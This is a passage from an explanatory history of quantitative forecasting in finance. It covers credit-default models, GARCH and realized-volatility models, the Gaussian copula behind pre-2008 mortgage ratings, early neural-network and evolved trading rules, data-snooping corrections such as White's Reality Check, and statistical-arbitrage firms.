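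They ran a walk-forward test, fitting the model on three months of outcomes and forecasting the next three, in ten overlapping rounds from May 2008 to April 2009. For every 10,000 customers in the first quarter of 2009, 257 fell 90 days behind. The model flagged 319 customers, including 213 of those 257. It therefore caught 83% of the defaulters, and two-thirds of its warnings were right. (Overall accuracy was 98.5%, but calling every customer safe would have scored 97.4%.)

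Many of the customers the model correctly flagged were already late on payments when it made the forecast. In the first round, the average score was 61.2 for customers who went on to fall 90 days behind and 1.0 for the rest. Among customers who were fully up to date at the time of the forecast, the averages still differed, but by much less, at 10.3 and 0.7.

Khandani and colleagues estimated that acting on the forecasts would have saved the bank between 6% and 25% of its losses. The bank would have saved this money by freezing the unused credit of risky customers, who tend to borrow more just before they default. A rough calculation with some of their assumptions gives a figure in the middle of that range. It assumes that each of the 10,000 customers owes $1,000 and that defaulters would otherwise increase their debt by 30%.

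| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Losses without the model: 257 × $1,300 | $334,100 |
| Saved by freezing credit for 213 defaulters: 213 × $300 | $63,900 |
| Interest lost on 106 good customers, at 5% a year for three years: 106 × $150 | $15,900 |
| Net saving | $48,000, or 14% of losses |

This was a simulation, so the bank did not actually freeze anyone's credit. If it had, some customers might have defaulted sooner or taken their business elsewhere. The comparison with the standard credit score also does not show how much of the improvement came from the trees and how much from the transaction records, which a simpler model could have used too.

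### Do newer methods help?

In 1977 Altman and two colleagues built a successor to the Z-score and tested linear and nonlinear versions of it. The nonlinear version was more accurate than the linear one on the companies used to fit it, but less accurate on new companies.

The statistician David Hand thought this was typical. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), he argued that simple methods capture most of the available accuracy, and that the remaining gain is often too small to hold up in practice. He picked ten standard data sets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, the technique behind the Z-score, with the best result he could find in the literature for each. The linear method achieved at least 85% of the best result's improvement over always guessing the most common class, and over 90% in most cases.

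This measure understates how much worse simple methods can be. On one of the ten data sets, the best method was wrong 1.4% of the time and the linear one 8.3%, nearly six times as often, yet the linear method still scored 91% of the improvement. If each error costs a bank thousands of dollars, the ratio of the error rates matters more.

Hand's evidence from lending is harder to dismiss. He had data on 92,258 two-year personal loans that a large UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear rule and a decision tree to half of the first 5,000 customers, then tracked both rules on later customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used the tree much before then, because it would have had to wait two years to learn which of the first 5,000 customers repaid, and by that time it had reached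 roughly the 40,000th.

Hand attributed this to customers changing along with the economy, competitors and the bank's own advertising. Simple rules rely on broad differences between good and bad borrowers, which persist, while complex rules also rely on finer patterns that are more likely to disappear. Lenders also never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, so they have repayment data only on those they accepted but need to judge everyone who applies.

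Jerome Friedman, who helped invent several of the newer methods, replied that overenthusiasm about a method does not rule out real progress (Friedman (2006), in *Comment*). Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances but questioned how large they were in practice. He accepted Friedman's example of software that reads handwritten zip codes, but suggested it works partly because handwriting changes so little.

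Khandani and colleagues avoided the two-year wait because a card customer can fall 90 days behind within three months. They could refit their model on fresh outcomes in each of the ten rounds, and its accuracy did not decline even though the rounds covered the worst of the financial crisis. The case for complex models therefore looks better in card lending than in longer loans.

Later benchmarks also partly favour the newer methods. *Primer on Using Neural Networks for Forecasting Market Variables* (Hamid, 2004) reported that early comparisons of neural networks with statistical models of company failure had been mixed. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight consumer and business loan data sets and found that several beat the traditional scorecard equation. They recommended random forests, which average the forecasts of many trees, as the new standard of comparison.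 In 2021 Björn Gunnarsson and colleagues found that boosted trees did best and that deep neural networks were no better than shallow ones. But both teams split their data at random, so they trained and tested their models on borrowers from the same period, and their results don't address Hand's objection about change over time.

### ARCH and GARCH

Volatility is predictable because, as Fama noted, large price changes tend to follow one another. In 1982 the economist Robert Engle turned this tendency into a model. He called it ARCH, for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which means roughly that the variance changes over time and depends on the recent past. Let ε(t) be the unexpected part of the return on day t, and σ²(t) its variance, as forecast the day before. Then

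σ²(t) = ω + α₁ε²(t − 1) + α₂ε²(t − 2) + … + α_qε²(t − q)

Yesterday's surprise raises today's forecast whether it was good or bad, because the equation squares it. The drawback is that markets stay turbulent for weeks, so the model needs many lags and a coefficient for each. Tim Bollerslev, Engle's student, fixed this in 1986 by adding the previous forecast to the equation. His model, GARCH(1,1), where the G stands for "generalized", has only three coefficients:

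σ²(t) = ω + αε²(t − 1) + βσ²(t − 1)

Yesterday's forecast was itself calculated from earlier surprises, so the equation includes all past surprises, with weights multiplied by β for each day further back.

For a stock index, typical values might be ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, with returns in percent. The long-run variance is ω/(1 − α − β) = 0.02/0.02 = 1, which means a volatility of 1% a day. Suppose the market has been at that level and then falls unexpectedly by 5%. The forecast for the next day is

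σ² = 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.92, a volatility of 1.71%

For the day after that, nobody yet knows the next surprise, but its expected square is 2.92. The forecast is therefore

σ² = 0.02 + (0.08 + 0.90) × 2.92 = 2.88, a volatility of 1.70%

The extra variance shrinks by 2% a day, so it halves in about 34 trading days. If the next day is quiet, with a surprise of only 0.5%, the forecaster lowers the second figure to 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 2.92 = 2.67, a volatility of 1.63%.

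Researchers soon proposed hundreds of variants. In a 2005 paper, Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde tested 330 of them to see whether any beat a GARCH(1,1). They fitted each model to daily returns on the dollar–mark exchange rate and on IBM shares, then compared a year of one-day-ahead forecasts using tests that corrected for data snooping.

They found no evidence that any model beat GARCH(1,1) for the exchange rate, but some clearly beat it for IBM. The successful models let bad news raise volatility more than good news of the same size. This is a well-known feature of share prices that GARCH(1,1) misses, because its squared term ignores whether news is good or bad. So a more complicated model helped when it added a real feature of the market, and otherwise made little difference.

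### Better measurements, then better models

Hansen and Lunde could test forecasts precisely only because they had good measurements of volatility to score them against. Nobody observes volatility directly. If a share rises 3% in the morning and falls back to where it started in the afternoon, its return for the day is zero, even though its price moved a lot. For years researchers had scored forecasts against squared daily returns, and by that measure GARCH looked poor.

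Torben Andersen and Bollerslev showed in 1998 that GARCH forecasts had seemed poor mostly because of how their accuracy was measured. They instead measured each day's volatility by adding up the squared returns from every five minutes of the day. This sum, or strictly its square root, is now called *realized volatility*. GARCH forecasts explained only about 5% of the variation in the German mark's squared daily returns, but nearly half of the variation in the new measure.

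The same measurements also make good inputs. In 2009 Fulvio Corsi published a model called HAR, which forecasts tomorrow's realized variance (RV) from its averages over the last day, week and month:

RV(tomorrow) = c + b₁RV(day) + b₂RV(week) + b₃RV(month)

The HAR model is simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet, but it has been hard to improve on. Kim Christensen, Mathias Siggaard and Bezirgen Veliyev found in a 2023 study that trees and neural networks beat HAR models on the stocks in the Dow Jones average, especially over longer horizons. Francesco Audrino and Jonathan Chassot found the opposite in *HARd to Beat* (2024), which covered more than 1,400 stocks. Once they chose HAR's training window carefully and refitted the model often, extensively tuned machine-learning models could not beat it.

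Some researchers have since turned to general-purpose forecasting models, trained on data from many fields. In 2025 Anubha Goel and colleagues tested one of these, Google's TimesFM, on realized volatility. Without further training, it was a reasonable baseline. After they repeatedly retrained it on new financial data, it beat standard econometric models by a statistically significant margin. Frequent updating also improved HAR's forecasts, so TimesFM's advantage may be smaller against a simple model that is updated as often.

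### Why these forecasts work

Default risk and volatility both change slowly. In the example above, a shock to volatility lasts for weeks, whereas one day's stock return barely helps predict the next. Companies and households tend to run down their money over months or years before they default, and a model can detect the losses, late payments and falling deposits along the way.

Competition can remove the profit from trading on these patterns without removing the patterns themselves. Option prices contain traders' forecast of volatility, called *implied volatility*, and a trader makes money only by forecasting more accurately. Hamid found that a neural network predicted the volatility of S&P 500 futures more accurately than implied volatility did, but he did not test whether trading on the difference would have been profitable after costs. Most users of volatility forecasts don't need a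 better forecast than everyone else's, though. A bank estimating how much it could lose next week benefits from an accurate forecast even if every other bank has the same one.

When lenders change how they decide who gets a loan, the link between a borrower's score and the chance of default can change too. This is a weakness of default forecasts that volatility forecasts mostly lack.

### The mortgage models before 2008

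In the years before 2008, US lenders sold a large share of their riskier mortgages to investors. Banks pooled thousands of loans and divided the payments into slices. Losses hit the lowest slice first and the top slice last, so the top slice was safe unless a very large number of borrowers defaulted together. Investors therefore needed to forecast how likely each loan was to default and how strongly defaults were linked.

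A formula for the second, the *Gaussian copula*, came from a paper that the analyst David Li published in 2000. In its simplest form, loan i defaults if

√ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ < Φ⁻¹(p)

M stands for conditions that all borrowers share, such as house prices, and Eᵢ for each borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Each loan defaults with probability p because the threshold is set at Φ⁻¹(p), which is −1.64 if p is 5%. The correlation ρ sets how much the shared conditions matter. If ρ is 0, defaults are independent and the default rate of a large pool is almost perfectly predictable. If ρ is 1, either every borrower defaults or none does.

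Consider a top slice that loses money only if more than 20% of the loans in a very large pool default. The formula gives these chances:

| Chance that each loan defaults (p) | Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the top slice loses money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1 in 51 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 1 in 23 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1 in 7 |

Modest errors in the inputs can turn a nearly riskless investment into a bad one. Forecasters had little data for estimating those inputs, because house prices had been rising across most of the country. A borrower in trouble could usually sell the house or refinance, so few defaulted, and those who did had mostly suffered a personal misfortune. When prices fell nationwide, millions of borrowers lost those options at the same time.

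The problem was worse for collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, many of which pooled the riskier slices of other mortgage pools. In a large pool the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so whether a slice fails depends almost entirely on M. If M is bad enough to wipe out one such slice, it will probably wipe out similar slices of other pools, so combining a hundred of them does little to spread the risk. Rating agencies nevertheless used versions of Li's formula to give large parts of these CDOs the top rating. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12% chance that a AAA-rated CDO would fail to pay within five years, but about 28% of them failed.

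Based on the table, the inputs to the Gaussian copula seem to have done more damage than the formula itself. With a higher default rate and a higher correlation, the same formula would have produced risk estimates high enough to deter investors. Critics have blamed the formula because it makes extreme joint defaults too rare. They are partly right, since for any correlation below 1 the modelled link between two borrowers weakens as the events become more extreme.

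Estimates of the first input, the chance that each loan defaults, were wrong partly because of the models themselves. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig explained how in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), using data on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) made between 1997 and 2006. Two applicants may have the same credit score and want to borrow the same share of a house's value, but a loan officer may learn in conversation that one of them is likely to lose her job. A lender that keeps its loans will refuse her or charge her more, but one that plans to sell the loan has little reason to, because investors will see only the credit score and the share borrowed, and will pay the same for both loans.

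The data fit this account. As lenders sold more of their loans, the interest rates they charged depended increasingly on the few facts they reported to investors and less on anything else they knew. Borrowers who got loans also became riskier than earlier borrowers who looked the same on paper. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from the early years, when lenders sold fewer of them, and applied it to later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall was largest for borrowers whose paperwork contained the least information, such as those who had not documented their income.

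Falling house prices also pushed defaults above the forecasts, so the timing alone proves little. A 2010 study by Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Seru and Vig tried to isolate the effect of selling loans. Lenders could sell loans more easily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Borrowers just above that line should have been slightly safer than those just below it, but on loans with little documentation they defaulted about 10% to 25% more often. In 2014, Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman argued instead that lenders used 620 as a cutoff for their own screening, whether or not they meant to sell the loan, and so looked harder at applicants below it. On either view, the score had changed how carefully lenders examined borrowers, and a model fitted to scores and past defaults could not account for that.

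## 1988 to 2000: neural networks and evolved trading rules

Simple equations could forecast defaults and volatility, but researchers had used them to find almost no predictable patterns in prices. By the late 1980s they had a new reason to look again. Serial correlation measures only straight-line relationships, and a series can be predictable without any. Suppose a stock gains 0.1% on average the day after a 3% move in either direction, and loses 0.1% on average the day after a 1% move in either direction. The correlation between one day's return and the next is zero because the rises and falls cancel out, but anyone who knew the rule could trade on it. A neural network can learn such a rule without anyone guessing its form first.

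### A small network

The networks of this period were tiny by later standards. A typical one took the last few daily returns as inputs, combined them in a handful of *hidden units*, and produced one forecast. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

h = G(a₀ + a₁r(t − 1) + a₂r(t − 2) + …), where G(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

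The forecast is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

forecast of r(t) = b₀ + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + …

Without G, this would reduce to a linear model like those of Box and Jenkins. With it, each hidden unit works like a soft switch, and two switches are enough for the example above. Let r be yesterday's return in percent, and set

h₁ = G(4r − 8), h₂ = G(−4r − 8), forecast = −0.1 + 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂

The first switch turns on when the stock has risen more than 2%, and the second when it has fallen more than 2%. After a 3% rise, h₁ is 0.98 and h₂ is almost 0, so the forecast is about 0.1%. After a 3% fall, the two values swap and the forecast is the same. After a 1% move, both switches are nearly off and the forecast is about −0.1%.

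The computer finds the weights by *backpropagation*. It starts with random weights, makes a forecast for one day in the training data and measures the error. Then it works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. If the stock in the example rose 0.5% after its 3% rise, the error is 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, b₁ increases by 0.1 × 0.4 × h₁, or about 0.04, from 0.20 to 0.24. The weight on r inside the first switch changes by 0.1 × 0.4 × b₁ × h₁(1 − h₁) × r, or only about 0.0004, because the switch is already almost fully on. The computer repeats this for every day in the sample, and may go through the whole sample thousands of times.

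The user still has to choose the size of the network. Hamid notes that no formula gives the right number of layers, so users have to experiment, and cites a rule of thumb that a network should have between half and twice as many hidden units as inputs. With 15 inputs, that leaves 23 sizes to try. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that a researcher who experiments with such settings for long enough can get excellent results on a series both in-sample and out-of-sample. Out-of-sample data that helped to choose the network no longer provide an independent test.

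### White's test on IBM

In one of the first careful tests, *Economic prediction using neural networks* (1988), the econometrician Halbert White searched for nonlinear patterns in the daily returns of IBM shares. He trained a network with five hidden units to predict each day's return from the previous five days' returns. The training data covered 1,000 days from 1974 to 1978, and he set aside the 500 days before that period and the 500 days after it for testing.

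A linear model with the same inputs had an R² of 0.8% on the training data, hardly more than the 0.5% that five useless inputs would average by chance. The network's R² was 17.5%. Forecasts that accurate on new data would have been extremely valuable, but on the other 1,000 days the network's forecasts had almost no correlation with IBM's returns. White concluded that the network would not make anyone rich, and that it had either fitted noise or learned patterns that existed only during the training period.

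He was surprised that such a small network could overfit so much data. A network of this size has 36 weights. A linear regression with 36 coefficients would get an R² of about 3.5% on 1,000 days of pure noise. The network's R² was five times as high, on data that was probably mostly noise. One likely reason is that hidden units can fit a few extreme days, which contribute most of the squared error.

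### Economic series and exchange rates

White had more success forecasting the wider economy. In *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Swanson and White (1995) forecast nine US series, including unemployment, interest rates and corporate profits, over 45 quarters ending in 1993. They took unusual care to avoid look-ahead error. Governments keep revising economic figures long after publishing them, so Swanson and White recorded each figure as it first appeared, from every monthly issue of an official bulletin between 1960 and 1993.

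They refitted their networks every quarter on a moving window of data. A formula called the Schwarz criterion chose the inputs and the number of hidden units, from none to five:

SIC = log(average squared error) + (number of coefficients) × log(n) ÷ n

Here n is the number of quarters in the window, and the model with the lowest score is selected. With 76 quarters, an extra coefficient lowers the score only if it cuts the squared error by more than about 5.5%.

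The networks often forecast better than linear models with fixed inputs. One quarter ahead, both kinds of model had smaller errors than the median professional forecaster on most of the nine series. But nonlinearity played "quite a minor role" in the improvement, most of which came from a version with no hidden units that chose its linear inputs afresh each quarter. The formula for choosing models also did not reliably pick the ones that would forecast well. In earlier work on interest rates, Swanson and White had needed what they called an "insanity filter" for the network's wildest forecasts.

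Exchange rates were a harder test, since Meese and Rogoff had found no model that reliably beat the random walk. Kuan and Liu (1993), in *Forecasting Exchange Rates Using Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks*, used daily prices of five currencies against the dollar from March 1980 to January 1985. They tried 30 network sizes in two designs: feedforward, in which information flows only from the inputs to the forecast, and recurrent, in which the hidden units also receive their own values from the day before, so older returns can still affect the forecast. They ran a walk-forward test on the training data and kept the three networks of each design with the smallest errors.

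None of the chosen networks had significantly smaller squared errors than the random walk over the last 50, 100 or 150 days, but many predicted the direction of change correctly about 60% of the time for every currency except the Canadian dollar. By the arithmetic used earlier for the 51% forecaster, a 60% success rate on equal daily bets would mean a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 before costs.

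There are good reasons to doubt a result that large. Kuan and Liu fitted one network for the British pound by two methods, and it was right on 59 of the last 100 days with one and 40 with the other. The US dollar was also rising steeply against four of the five currencies, all but the Canadian dollar. The German mark lost about an eighth of its value over the last 150 days. Given the mark's volatility, a steady decline of that size would make it fall on about 55% of days. Always betting on the dollar would therefore have done better than tossing a coin, which was the benchmark for direction.

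In *Rule Inference for Financial Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks* (1997), Giles, Lawrence and Tsoi reported "excellent performance" on exchange rates. In a fuller account published in 2001, they reported predicting the next day's direction correctly 52.9% of the time. That rate is more believable than 60%, and would still produce an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.9 if it continued and trading were free.

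### Lasers, sunspots and markets

In 1991 the physicists Neil Gershenfeld and Andreas Weigend organized a competition at the Santa Fe Institute to compare forecasting methods on data from several fields. They published the first part of each series and held back the rest, so entrants could not tune their models on the data they had to forecast.

One series was the intensity of an infrared laser, which oscillated more and more strongly, suddenly collapsed, and then began again. Entrants received 1,000 measurements and had to forecast the next 100. Eric Wan won with a neural network whose squared errors averaged about 3% of the series' variance, an R² of 97%. Tim Sauer came second, at about 8%, with a method that found earlier stretches resembling the latest one and fitted a linear model to what had followed them. Other entries, including some neural networks, did far worse, so success depended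 on skill as well as the type of model.

Another series contained prices of the Swiss franc in dollars, recorded quote by quote. The entrants' best forecasts were about as good as assuming that the price would not change.

The laser's behaviour was chaotic, meaning that small differences grew quickly, but it followed a few physical equations with very little noise. A short run of measurements was therefore almost enough to identify the laser's current state, and similar runs had been followed by similar behaviour. Identical runs of exchange rates, however, can be followed by opposite pieces of news. Traders also remove patterns in the franc by trading on them, and nothing similar can happen to a laser.

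McCluskey's master's thesis, *Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks and Genetic Programs* (1993), found a similar divide between sunspots and stocks. McCluskey trained several kinds of network on yearly sunspot numbers from 1700 to 1920 and tested them on 1921 to 1979. In its best run, an ordinary backpropagation network that used the previous 12 years as inputs had squared errors equal to 17% of the variance. The average of five later runs was 31%, so the best run alone overstates the network's accuracy. The networks still clearly predicted sunspots, but they did "quite poorly" on new data for weekly changes in the S&P 500, which McCluskey attributed to the low ratio of signal to noise.

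### Evolving a trading rule

McCluskey also tried *genetic programming*, which searches for a whole rule instead of the weights in a fixed formula. It borrows from natural selection, and for trading rules it usually works like this:

1. The computer creates several hundred rules, often at random. One might be "own stocks if today's price is above its 50-day average", and another "own stocks if the 20-day high is above 1.02 times the 10-day low".
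2. It calculates how much money each rule would have made on the training data.
3. It picks pairs of rules as parents, favouring the profitable ones.
4. It swaps parts between the parents, which is called *crossover*. The two rules above could produce "own stocks if today's price is above 1.02 times the 10-day low".
5. It makes a few random changes, or *mutations*, such as turning a 50-day average into a 90-day one or "above" into "below".
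6. The new rules replace weaker ones, and the process repeats for dozens of generations.

McCluskey started from three rules chosen by hand and scored their descendants with the formula

fitness = 1 − 0.8 × (profit from holding the S&P 500 ÷ profit from the rule)

with a minimum of zero. If the index gained 50% and the rule gained 100%, the rule's fitness was 0.6. A rule that only matched the index got 0.2. The evolved rules did no better on new stock-market data than the networks had.

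A search this powerful will easily find rules that made money by chance. Two later teams therefore added a stage between training and testing. They kept a rule only if it also did well in a *selection period* that the breeding had not used, and then tested it on later years. Christopher Neely, Paul Weller and Robert Dittmar used this method on currencies in a 1997 study, and Franklin Allen and Risto Karjalainen used it on the US stock market in a 1999 study.

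| | Allen and Karjalainen | Neely, Weller and Dittmar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market | S&P 500, daily, 1928 to 1995 | Six exchange rates, daily, 1974 to 1995 |
| Training and selection | Five years, then two more, from ten starting dates | 1975 to 1977, then 1978 to 1980 |
| Test | The years after each selection period | 1981 to 1995 |
| Choice each day | Stocks or riskless bills | Which of two currencies to hold |
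| Cost of each one-way trade | 0.1%, 0.25% or 0.5% | 0.05% in the test |
| Result after costs | No consistent gain over holding stocks | Average excess returns of about 1% to 6% a year |

The stock-market rules tended to hold stocks when returns were higher and volatility was lower. Allen and Karjalainen found that serial correlation in the index could explain most of this, but some of that correlation is spurious. Some shares in an index don't trade near the end of the day, so their prices don't reflect late news until the next morning. After good news, the index then seems to rise two days in a row, but nobody could have bought those shares at the old prices. Monthly averaging had created a similar false pattern in Cowles's data.

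The currency rules had lower trading costs and an easier benchmark than the stock rules. Stocks rise over time, so a rule that sells them gives up an average gain of several percent a year, whereas holding one major currency instead of another earns little on average. But the currency profits were modest for the risk. Exchange rates had a volatility of about 11% a year, so an excess return of 3% gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.3. Over 15 years, that is barely more than one standard error above zero. The evidence is stronger for the German mark rules, which earned about 6% a year, or about two standard errors above zero.

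In 2009 Neely, Weller and Joshua Ulrich examined how profitable currency trading rules remained after researchers published them. They concluded that the profits of the 1970s and 1980s were genuine, but that the simplest and best-known rules had stopped making money by the early 1990s. Profits from less familiar rules had also shrunk.

### Butter in Bangladesh

David Leinweber, a quantitative investor, wanted to show his colleagues how easily a computer search can find a meaningless pattern. He searched a United Nations database for anything that matched the yearly level of the S&P 500 over about ten years. Butter production in Bangladesh matched it with an R² of 75%. Adding American butter and cheese production raised the R² to 95%, and adding the sheep populations of both countries raised it to 99%. He intended the example as a joke, but so many people asked for a paper about it that he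 wrote *Stupid Data Miner Tricks* (Leinweber, 1995).

The match between butter production and a stock index was easier to find than it looks, because stock indices and farm output both tend to drift upwards, and any two drifting series are likely to be highly correlated over ten years. Yearly *changes* in butter production would probably have fitted yearly stock returns much less well, but a search through enough series would eventually have found one that fitted the returns too.

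Leinweber's second example needed no search. He fitted a curve with ten coefficients to ten year-end values of the index, using only the date as an input, and it passed exactly through every point. Its forecast for the end of 1993 was −64,311, but the index was in the mid-400s. He added that year to the data, used a curve with one more coefficient, and got a forecast of 82,931 for 1994.

Nobody would trade on either of these models, but a model with equally good statistics and more sensible inputs, such as interest rates and housing starts, might be just as worthless. Leinweber recommended holding back some data, but warned that each look at that data is more snooping. Some forecasters therefore kept a third portion "in the vault" until the end. He also suggested running the entire model-building process on random numbers. If the resulting model looks about as good as the real one, the real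 one is probably worthless.

### White's Reality Check

A researcher who tests many rules needs to know how good the best of them would look by luck alone. If 1,000 unrelated rules have no skill and each has ten years of results, the best will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1 on average, which would look statistically significant if it were the only rule tested.

Real trading rules are related, though, which makes the calculation harder. A rule based on a 50-day average makes almost the same trades as one based on a 51-day average, so testing both is little different from testing one. White developed a method that accounts for this, which he circulated in 1997 and published in 2000 as *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*.

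Let d be the amount by which a rule beats a benchmark on a given day. White's null hypothesis is that even the best rule has no real advantage:

largest expected d among all the rules tried ≤ 0

The test statistic is the best rule's average d over n days, multiplied by √n. To find out how large it would be by luck, White used a *bootstrap*, which creates imaginary histories from the real one:

1. Draw blocks of consecutive days at random from the real data, with repeats allowed, until they make up a history of the original length. Using blocks preserves patterns such as runs of volatile days.
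2. Calculate every rule's average d over this same imaginary history, so that similar rules still win and lose together.
3. Subtract each rule's average d in the real data. This removes any real or apparent skill and leaves only the luck of the draw.
4. Record the largest result, multiplied by √n.
5. Repeat this several hundred times or more.

The *p-value* is the share of imaginary histories in which the luckiest rule did at least as well as the best rule did in reality. If the best rule beat the benchmark by 6% a year, and the luckiest rule did at least that well in 300 of 1,000 imaginary histories, the p-value is 0.30 and the 6% is weak evidence of skill.

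In 1999, Ryan Sullivan, Allan Timmermann and White applied the test to 7,846 trading rules, including filters, moving averages and rules based on trading volume, using the Dow Jones average from 1897 to 1996. The most profitable rule over the whole century was one of the simplest. It was to buy when the index was above its five-day average and sell short when it was below. This earned about 17% a year before costs, with a p-value close to zero even after correcting for the search across all the rules.

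The pattern this rule exploited was real, but investors may not have been able to profit from it. The rule traded about 63 times a year, and a cost of 0.27% per trade would have wiped out its profit. Most investors paid more than that until some time after 1975, when American brokers stopped charging fixed commissions. From 1987 to 1996, when trading was much cheaper, the rule earned less than 3% a year before costs, which was no longer statistically significant.

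For S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996, by contrast, the best rule had a p-value of about 0.04 when judged alone, which many journals would have accepted as significant. Adjusting for the other rules tested raised the p-value to about 0.9.

The Reality Check can be too lenient or too strict. It corrects only for the rules on the list, and traders had probably tried and abandoned many others before researchers compiled it. Moving averages were famous in the 1990s partly because they had worked in the past, so a test of even one of them was biased by other people's searches. Adding many terrible rules to the list can also make the test miss a good one, because the bootstrap still allows for those rules getting lucky. Peter Hansen published a version in 2005 that reduces this problem. The Reality Check and its successors later became part of a wider literature on overfitted backtests and published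 stock-market predictors.

### What sellers claimed

By the mid-1990s investors could buy more than 20 neural-network programs designed for financial markets. Leinweber saw one advertised as able to "forecast any market, using any data". He did not doubt the claim, because a program with enough flexible methods can always produce a model of something.

A chart could make almost any such program look good. Hellström (1999), in *Data Snooping in the Stock Market*, discusses how hard it is to judge forecasts of a series that is nearly a random walk. A program that repeats yesterday's price as its forecast for today will typically have an R² of about 97% against the average price over a year, and its forecast line will follow the real one closely. The forecast is still useless for trading because it never predicts a change.

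In 1990 a team from Fujitsu and Nikko Securities reported excellent simulated profits from a neural network for timing trades on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. According to *Forecasting*, hedge funds began experimenting with networks in the mid-1980s, and their early success encouraged others to follow. Outsiders have little way of checking how successful these funds were. Private trading firms such as Prediction Company, which physicists founded in Santa Fe in 1991, had good reason to keep their methods and results secret, and funds that lost money usually closed without publishing anything.

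The academic record is easier to examine but may be no more representative. Hamid listed about 100 studies of neural networks in economics and finance and found them mostly encouraging. The vast majority had appeared outside finance journals, and their referees may have been less likely to ask about trading costs or a random-walk benchmark. Neural networks did not always beat simpler methods. *Industry Based Fundamental Analysis*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, used company accounts to pick stocks and found that logistic regression, the equation behind the traditional credit scorecard, earned higher returns than neural networks or genetic algorithms. Researchers who found nothing often had trouble publishing, while anyone who found a rule that worked could make more money by keeping it secret, so the published studies could make these methods look either better or worse than they were.

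## Since 1988: the trading firms that profited

Some of the firms that kept their methods secret did make money, and enough of their results have reached investors, journalists and tax collectors to suggest that the best were not just lucky. Several relied on *statistical arbitrage*, which means making many small bets that prices will return to their usual relationship with one another. (Ordinary arbitrage, buying something in one market and selling the same thing for more in another, carries almost no risk. A single statistical bet can easily lose.)

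### A pair trade

The simplest version uses two similar stocks. Suppose the shares of two soft-drink makers, A and B, usually move together. A trader rescales both prices to $100 and finds that over the past year the gap between them had a standard deviation of $2. Then B drops to $96 while A is at $101. The gap is now $5, or 2.5 standard deviations, so the trader buys $10,000 of B and sells short $10,000 of A.

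| Prices two weeks later | Gain on B | Gain on A | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market falls, both at $97 | $104 | $396 | $500 |
| Market rises, both at $106 | $1,042 | −$495 | $547 |
| A still at $101, B at $91 | −$521 | $0 | −$521 |

If the gap closes, the trader makes about $500 whether the market rises or falls, minus about $40 if each of the four trades costs 0.1%. Whether the gap closes depends on what caused it. One cause, according to Skiena's *Lecture 23*, is a single large investor changing position. In that case B should recover once the selling stops, and the trader's profit is in effect a fee for buying from an investor who wanted to sell quickly. But if B fell because it lost its biggest customer, it may keep falling, as in the last row.

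Evan Gatev, William Goetzmann and Geert Rouwenhorst tested a mechanical version of pairs trading on US stocks from 1962 to 2002. They paired stocks whose prices had moved most closely together, then for six months traded each pair whenever the gap between its prices exceeded two standard deviations. The 20 closest pairs earned excess returns of up to 11% a year with half the volatility of the S&P 500, according to LeCompte's summary in *Classic Paper*. Like the moving averages that White's colleagues tested, pairs trading was already famous for having worked, so this backtest has some data-snooping bias. In 2010 Binh Do and Robert Faff found that the strategy's profits had been declining.

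### Morgan Stanley and its successors

Morgan Stanley's traders were using the method by the mid-1980s. The programmer Gerry Bamberger had the idea, and Nunzio Tartaglia built a group of physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists around it. The group reportedly made $50 million in 1987 and expanded its positions the next year to about $900 million of stocks bought and $900 million sold short. Results then deteriorated. Tartaglia left in 1989, according to WatersTechnology's *TST Interviews Nunzio Tartaglia*, and the bank disbanded the group.

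Bamberger had by then taken the idea to Edward Thorp, a mathematician who ran his own fund. When Thorp's team simulated the original method on newer data, its returns kept falling, so they moved from pairs to whole portfolios. Each day, a model estimates how much of each stock's move comes from its industry and the wider economy, and the trader bets that part of the rest will reverse. If bank shares rise 2% and one typical bank rises 5%, the trader shorts that bank because of the unexplained 3%. The risk-analysis firm BARRA compared Thorp's trading history with 55 industry factors and 13 economic ones and found that they explained almost none of his returns.

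David Shaw, a computer scientist who had worked at Morgan Stanley, founded D. E. Shaw in 1988. Its Composite fund returned 18.5% in 2025 and its Oculus fund an estimated 28.2%, according to *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025* (Kumar, 2026). Both funds combine many strategies, some of which depend on human judgment, so their returns are weak evidence of how well statistical arbitrage still works. Returns also varied widely among quantitative firms that year, with an AQR fund gaining 19.6% and a Winton fund 7.4%.

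Morgan Stanley tried again in 1993 with a group under Peter Muller, later called PDT. Bloomberg estimated the group earned more than 20% a year on average through 2010. PDT became independent soon afterwards and managed $19 billion by June 2026.

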